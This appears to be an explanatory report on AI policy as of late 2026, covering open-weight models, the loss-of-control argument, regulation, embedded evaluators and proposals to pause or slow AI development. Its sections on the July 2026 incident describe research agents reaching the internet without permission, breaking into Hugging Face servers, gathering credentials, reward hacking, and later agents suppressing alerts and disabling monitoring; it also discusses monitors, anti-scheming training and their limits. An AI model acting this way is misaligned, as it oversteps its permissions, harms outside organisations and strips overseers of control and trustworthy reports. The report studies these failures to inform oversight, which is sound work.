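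Supporters of open-weight models argue, with good reason, that openness helps defenders. A bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending its code to an outside company, and no provider can withdraw the model or refuse a legitimate security test. Small organisations do not have to wait for vetting. Some of AISI's safety research depends on access to the weights.

The competitive argument for open weights is that closed models leave a few companies in control of prices and access. Open-weight models can be much cheaper, though this helps attackers too. One long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. If American and European developers stopped publishing weights, customers who want open models could turn to Chinese ones. All three open-weight models that AISI has tested or planned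 to test since spring come from China, so a Western ban would not have stopped their release.

Delaying the release of an open-weight model is a more modest option than a ban. A developer could first test the model for dangerous abilities and, if it found any, hold back the weights until defenders had used an equally capable model to repair their systems. Unlike publication, a delay is reversible. But it would need agreement between countries to have much effect, since a single developer that refused could defeat it by releasing a comparable model.

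The case for withholding model weights is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can fix a flaw in days and send the fix to millions of computers, while a vaccine takes months to develop and people have to receive it one by one. Vaccine researchers are also easier to identify than everyone who maintains software, so vetting would exclude fewer of the people who need access.

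Developers may be able to release a model without its most dangerous biological knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed hazardous biology texts from the data before training. The resulting models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material, and their unrelated abilities did not decline. However, the models were small and could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt.

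## What is proposed to keep AI systems under human control?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. Nobody had told these agents to break in. OpenAI eventually stopped them, so this was not loss of control in the full sense, but the incident is a useful test of the argument that such a loss could happen.

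### The argument for loss of control

The argument has four premises:

1. Developers will build AI systems that can outperform people at activities such as planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. Training will not give these systems exactly the goals that developers intend.
3. The systems will act with a lot of autonomy.
4. When a system acts against human intentions, people will fail to notice or correct it in time.

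Critics of the first premise accept that AI is improving but deny that capability on a computer amounts to power over the world. An AI system that is excellent at hacking still needs hardware, electricity and people who cooperate with it. "AI as Normal Technology" makes a similar objection. The usual reply is that anyone who can break into computers can already reach a great deal of money and infrastructure.

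The second premise follows from how training works. Developers can't write a goal directly into a large model. They reward outputs that score well, and the model learns whatever earns the reward, even when that isn't what they intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example of this problem, called *reward hacking*, in which an early program that was supposed to win a boat race learned to collect the same targets over and over without finishing the course.

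A good objection is that cheating in a game is very different from seizing power. Language models also learn from human writing and usually interpret requests sensibly, so their remaining errors may be small and scattered. Proponents of the argument reply that access and resources are useful for almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. The July incident gives this some support, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access for the group.

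People can withhold autonomy, the third premise. A company can require a person to approve every payment or every change to a database. But approvals take time, so a company that drops them can work faster than rivals that keep them. Permissions also have to be enforced. OpenAI had not given many of the agents internet access, but they obtained it anyway.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because small failures will probably come first and give people a warning. The July agents left written traces, and OpenAI shut them down. But the agents had regained internet access by 8 July, and OpenAI's security team received its first alert on 19 July. That eleven-day delay is long if later systems are faster or better at hiding what they do.

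Because the argument needs all its premises, its conclusion is less likely than any one of them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put numbers on a six-step version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022):

| Step, given the ones above it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building capable, goal-directed AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
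| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these figures give about 5%. Raising only the two 40% figures to 60% would give 12%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%. The figures are one person's judgement, so the table is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

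### What happened in 2026

OpenAI traces the July incident to training runs in May and June. The model mainly responsible was a research model the company never intended to release. Agents in training found ways to reach the internet and communicate with one another, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant it was. After they closed off the access and restarted the tests, the agents got out again.

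From 11 to 13 July the agents broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also reached systems belonging to other outside companies and, later, parts of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI linked it to the agents on 20 July. No OpenAI customer data was affected. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

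The agents carried out the attack to find answers to a difficult cybersecurity test, but their scores did not improve. Most already had the answer they needed and kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports similar incidents at Anthropic, in which Claude models left cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off and got into outside organisations' systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, worked with Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack and is now investigating Anthropic's incidents.

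METR had already warned of the problem. In May it published a study of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the study concluded that models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". A rogue deployment is an AI system running inside a company without the company's permission. The study assessed what models could do, so it is not evidence that any had started such a deployment.

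In October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That count comes from the plaintiff in a lawsuit, and the incidents may differ greatly in seriousness.

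### Misaligned aims or poor containment?

Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. Strong evidence supports his view. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later repeated them with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

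But better containment would only have hidden an existing problem. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed off-limits systems and communicated without permission during training, and that some of this behaviour earned rewards. One agent described the attack in its notes as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others refused to take part, which suggests that the task did not make the behaviour inevitable.

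The hundredfold reduction also shows how much the behaviour depends on circumstances. Suppose an agent attacks something in 1% of runs without safeguards and in 0.01% with them. A company that runs a million such tasks with safeguards should still expect 100 attacks.

Both explanations are therefore right if "misaligned" has its ordinary meaning, because the agents pursued a high score in ways their developer did not intend. OpenAI's account gives no evidence that they had a lasting plan of their own or were hostile to people. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). That is reassuring, but a break-in to an organisation's servers does much the same damage whatever the motive.

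### Alignment training

Alignment training rewards a model for behaving as its developers intend. Since July, OpenAI has put more weight on how an agent completes a task, and it rewards agents for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. This change makes sense because agents with no acceptable way to give up seem to have caused most of the trouble in the attack. Before the attack, none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 problems in the cybersecurity test. Those 198 made up 22% of the problems but 93% of the ones that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

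In the best-known test of such training, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models to consult written principles against acting covertly. In one model, o3, covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. However, the trained models' output also referred more often to the possibility of being in a test, and covert actions were less common when it did, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

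Reinforcement learning, a later, reward-based stage of training, can also work against human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI which found that, as this stage progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for. Developers have a strong commercial reason to do more of this training because it makes agents better at long tasks.

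### Monitoring

Many models write out their reasoning as they work. Developers can have other software scan this text for signs of cheating or attacks and alert a person. OpenAI already did this for many training runs in July, but not for the tests in which the agents breached Hugging Face. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

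This estimate is encouraging but probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI made it after the event, when it knew what to look for, and the next incident may look different. Monitoring also needs someone to respond. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitors need protection too, as the October report of agents disabling monitoring shows. A month later, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI published research which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

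### Safety cases

A safety case combines evidence from training, tests and monitoring in one argument that others can challenge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists four claims of this kind that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that tests do not bring out such behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If one of the claims fails, it is clear which part of the argument has to change.

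There is no direct evidence yet that safety cases prevent AI incidents. Other industries have used them for decades, with mixed results. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, although it had a safety case. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. An AI company under pressure to release a model could easily make the same mistake, which is an argument for having outsiders examine its safety case.

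### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that much of the risk depends on procedures that a tester who sees only the model can't check, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alerts.

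In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

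| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Material | Internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, except on customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Freely only with approved employees |
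| Publication | No company veto, but redactions in a few set categories | Two reports; the company can ask for redactions of confidential information |
| Can the evaluator explain what was withheld? | Yes, without revealing it | Yes |

Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it. This rule is important because employees often know which problems the records leave out. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

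Relations between employees and evaluators are already tense. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less.

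OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks more like contract work than independent assessment. He welcomes the programme but considers it a retreat from the original promise.

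Among Anthropic's evaluators, only METR has the highest of three levels of access, and those at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

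METR reduces its dependence on AI companies by raising money through donations. It received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But donations are not a reliable way to fund evaluators for a whole industry.

Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But METR has less power than those examiners, because it can only publish, while they work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that these assessments may be of little value if companies give their findings little weight when making decisions.

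### What governments require

By December 2026, several governments had rules or agreements for frontier developers, with very different means of enforcement.

| Check | Who is covered | What is examined | Who enforces it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Training, safeguards and internal use, within agreed limits | Nobody outside the companies | October and November 2026 |
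| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, through an outside auditor | The companies' own boards | Auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter duties for the most capable | Documentation, risk assessments, model tests and serious incidents | European Commission | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
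| California's frontier AI transparency law | Developers of the largest models, mostly those with revenue above $500 million | Published safety frameworks and serious incidents | State attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks and serious incidents | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | January 2027 |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which requires them to assess risks including loss of control.

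These duties apply only if a model reaches the European market, which is a weakness because the model behind the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only. California's law comes closer to covering such models because it requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to send the state summaries of their assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet both the Californian and the European rules.

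Under disclosure laws, developers still judge most of the evidence about themselves. Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who should check that evidence. As introduced, Senate Bill 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. This would reward companies for accepting an audit, but it could leave victims worse off if a certifier were too lenient. Assembly Bill 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

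Under the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor to check both, and a board committee to make sure problems are fixed. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

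CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the deadlines that the administration and the companies set on 3 December. Each company is to hire its auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and its board committee should have met. The accord is only a page long, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out, so its effect will depend heavily on what those standards contain.

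Courts may turn out to be a stronger check. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonta accused the company of making AI agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately ..." users (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

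As part of the case, California claims that OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive. If the court agrees, a company that signs a voluntary accord and ignores it could face a similar claim. That would give companies a reason to keep their promises, and perhaps also to promise less.

### Do safety rules protect large companies?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies can use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat". For example, a compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.025% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $50 million. Large developers can also afford the lawyers and engineers who help write technical standards.

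To avoid burdening small companies, legislators have mostly relied on exemptions. A company with $50 million in revenue, for example, is far below California's $500 million threshold. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a small company could build or copy a very capable model. A rule based on what a model can do would cover such cases, but it would also bring small companies back under the law.

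Voluntary schemes also entrench large companies. Six of the largest technology companies signed the White House accord, and two frontier developers are now deciding what embedded evaluation means. Smaller rivals have little influence over standards that customers and courts may later expect them to meet.

The other complaint is that rules slow innovation, especially when each state has its own. Tests and reports certainly take up skilled staff's time, but weak safeguards also disrupt work. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run after the July attack and describes the repairs as a significant cost and delay to its research. Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion it had done nothing to provoke.

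Governments could reduce the burden on small companies by paying for the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute already examines advanced models with public money. Extending this to small developers would cost taxpayers money, but evaluators would no longer depend on the companies they assess.

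## Should AI development be slowed or stopped?

Tests, audits and better monitoring take time, and developers keep training more capable models in the meantime. Some people therefore want to slow or stop development. People often treat four of their proposals as one in public debate.

| Proposal | What would stop | For whom | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Training of models above a set level | All developers | A minimum period, such as six months | The period runs out, or shared safety rules are ready |
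| Coordinated slower pace | Nothing outright, but each new step waits for safety work | Frontier developers, starting in democracies | As long as each step needs | The developer passes the tests for that step |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | Work on AI that far outperforms people, while other AI continues | Everyone | Indefinitely | Stated conditions, such as scientific agreement that it is safe |
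| Prepared option to halt | Nothing, unless governments use the option | Everyone the law or treaty covers | From the order to stop until governments lift it | A decision that the danger has passed |

A person can support one of these four and reject another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic campaigns for a slower pace, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The Americans who told pollsters that a slowdown would be good could have meant any of the four.

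### Pauses and prohibitions

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company that July. No leading developer announced a pause in response, and no government ordered one.

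The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no clear test for when training could resume. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also objects that researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so Amodei compares studying their alignment with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about research, but governments could have used the time to write laws.

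The same institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement does not specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met. Consensus may take a long time, since as many researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey wanted faster progress as wanted slower progress.

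Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system the goals its developers intend, so the first one would kill everyone, whichever country built it. They want an international authority to monitor any group of chips more powerful than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They would also ban research into more efficient AI methods. If a country defied the ban, they think others should be ready to destroy its data centre, by air strike if necessary. Such a strike could start a war between nuclear powers, so the proposal makes sense only to someone who thinks the danger from AI is even greater.

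In the United States, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

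The bill's definition of superintelligence could determine whether it bans a future technology or products that companies already sell. The definition in the summary includes AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that existing models already qualify. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower version, which covers AI that exceeds people in most domains.

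A bill to ban artificial superintelligence was unlikely to pass Congress when its sponsors introduced it in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies supported it. Even after the Democrats' success in the midterms, it would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to become law.

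Preparing to halt AI development would require less of governments now than halting it. In 2025, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, proposed an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally. Governments would track advanced chips, pass the necessary laws and agree on who could give the order. Barnett and Scher expect that the world will eventually need to use the switch, but people who are unsure about the danger can also support preparing it. Governments could still act too early or too late, and an authority that can stop a whole industry could misuse its power.

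### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

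He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which needs no agreement with rivals.

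The November sequel set out principles for a law that would require companies to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The law would let regulators block training, internal use or release if the risks were unacceptable.

The most specific proposal is a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build more capable AI. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait that exempts its safety research.

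To estimate the effect of such a limit, suppose that a developer needs either 180 or 30 days to build each generation of models and can't begin the next until the wait is over. The table gives the number of generations per year.

| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |

The wait matters most when AI has made development very fast, as Amodei intends. But progress could still accelerate. If a developer cut the time it takes to build a generation from 180 days to 30, then had to wait 90 days before starting the next, it would still go from two generations a year to three. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI similarly objects that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

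Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that approving models case by case can't work, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. This is a serious objection to any rule that depends on tests, including a pause that ends when a model passes them.

Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI likes many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company has supported would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has since promised to make advocating for his principles one of his top priorities, so the company's response to the next bill will be a better test of its commitment than the essay.

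Musk, who thinks research is unlikely to slow, has suggested a different compromise in which companies keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which mainly involved an unreleased model.

### What companies have done on their own

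Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some of their work later that year.

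| Company | What it held back | When | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Over |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Over |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Unclear for the cyber tests |
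| Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next frontier model | From November to at least January | Continuing |
| Anthropic | General release of some advanced models | Announced on 30 November | Continuing |

OpenAI said in September that it would end its pause only when confident in additional safeguards. By 1 December the UK AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated cyberattack, which involves tool use. This suggests that at least some of the paused work had restarted, but it does not show when or whether OpenAI lifted the whole pause. OpenAI had also cancelled the planned October release of an earlier version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

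None of these was a complete stop. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company's smaller research projects are continuing. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay.

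Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. Google did not wait, and Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Pauses by single companies show that a developer can postpone a major training run and put skilled staff to work on safety. They also give some idea of the financial cost. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, so investors do not seem to have been alarmed. But one day's price change is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks.

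An industry-wide pause would keep companies from losing ground to rivals that carried on, but it would be harder to enforce than a voluntary delay. Anthropic chose what to delay and can change its mind, while a general pause would have to bind even companies that disagreed with it and might cheat. A voluntary delay therefore provides little evidence about whether a compulsory one would work. It also can't show how much safer the industry would become, since other developers keep building.

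### The race problem

The February policy change illustrates why developers may race even if they would all prefer to slow down. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented scores rate each result for each developer, with 10 as the best.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A: 8, B: 8 | A: 2, B: 10 |
| **A races** | A: 10, B: 2 | A: 4, B: 4 |

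If B slows down, A scores 10 by racing and only 8 by slowing down. If B races, A scores 4 by racing and only 2 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both race and score 4, although both would have scored 8 if they had slowed down.

Now suppose that they promise to slow down and that inspectors might catch a cheat. If they catch A racing in secret, B starts racing too and A's score falls from 10 to 4. With a chance *p* of getting caught in time, A can expect:

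10 × (1 − *p*) + 4 × *p* = 10 − 6*p*

Keeping the promise is worth 8, so cheating is no longer the better choice if *p* is above one third. The agreement needs no fines, and inspectors do not have to catch every cheat, but they do have to be accurate. If they wrongly accuse an honest developer 10% of the time and the agreement then collapses, keeping the promise is worth only 7.6, and the chance of catching a cheat has to exceed 40%.

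Even if verification makes an agreement possible to keep, A and B may not enter one. With a 50% chance of detection, A scores 3 on average if it slows down while B cheats, and 4 if both race, so A will still race if it expects B to. With these numbers, A does better by slowing down only if it thinks B is more likely than not to slow down too.

The scores also depend on how dangerous each side thinks AI is. Two developers who agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares would expect to die even if they won, so neither would want to race. Two who thought the danger was slight might score a race at 9 each and see no reason for an agreement. Persuading the other side that AI is dangerous can therefore change the result as much as inspections can.

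More participants make an agreement more fragile. If each of five developers independently has a 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

### Can inspectors check chips and data centres?

Most proposals for verification focus on computing power, because inspectors can count chips but cannot see ideas or count copies of a program. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and large data centres are visible in satellite images.

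Yonadav Shavit described how inspections might work in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Governments track sales of advanced chips, so that inspectors know who has them.
2. The chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training.
3. The developer keeps a record of the data and methods it used.
4. Inspectors check some of the chips and rerun parts of the training. If the results do not match the snapshots, the developer may have hidden what it did.

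*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance with such agreements, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Using several together would make cheating harder. But Baker and colleagues say many of the tools have yet to be built or thoroughly tested, and warn that governments could abuse them.

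Developers could also get around a limit on training by spreading the work over many small sites, using chips that a government never registered, or improving a model on chips that are supposed to be running models for customers. Inspectors would need close access to the data centre to tell these uses apart, and companies and governments will worry that inspectors might steal their secrets.

A fixed limit also becomes weaker as methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a training run that needs 23,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in three years. Inspectors would have to lower the limit repeatedly and watch many more sites. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want such a low limit and a ban on research into efficiency, but both would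 require much more intrusive monitoring.

### What arms control does and does not support

Hostile powers can accept limits and check that the other side keeps them. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. They destroyed almost 2,700 of them and let each other's inspectors watch.

States have secretly violated other treaties when checks were missing or too narrow. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 included no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme after signing it. Iraq hid nuclear work from inspectors in the 1980s, when they mainly visited sites it had declared. An AI treaty would need a way to find undeclared data centres as well as access to known ones.

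The comparison with missiles has limits too. Unlike missiles, the chips that train a dangerous model can also run medical software. A thief can copy a model but not a warhead. Arms treaties often take years to negotiate, but Amodei thinks AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months.

Biology provides a closer precedent for a temporary pause. In 1974, leading scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They agreed on precautions the next year at a conference in Asilomar, California, and most of the work resumed under safety rules. That pause had a specific purpose and a clear end. It also involved a small community of researchers with little money at stake, which is no longer true of AI.

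### The case against slowing down

A delay would postpone benefits as well as risks. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year and a one-year delay lost all of them. With a world population of 8 billion, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points (1 million ÷ 8 billion). That threshold is very low for anyone who thinks the danger is real and that a delay would reduce it.

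Opponents can reasonably dispute that a pause would help. If companies kept buying chips during it, the first training run afterwards could be much larger than any before, and safety researchers would have less warning of what the resulting model could do. If only some developers paused, a less careful one could also take the lead.

This second worry is mostly about China. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-month pause in the United States alone could erase half or all of that lead. He wants to protect it by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But these restrictions make an agreement harder. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's *Global Times*, which called the September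 plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers".

The argument about China is much weaker against a pause that everybody joins than against a pause by one side. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. Amodei's other reasons against a pause, the benefits of AI and his confidence that companies can build it safely, would still apply to such a pause.

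President Trump opposes a slowdown and has said that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. He told the United Nations in September that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence". He uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so he was not necessarily promising to build systems that outperform all people. His opposition makes a federal limit on the pace of AI development unlikely while he is president.

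Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model. Such decisions can work when a company notices the problem and is able to wait, but they offer no protection from a company that neither notices nor waits.

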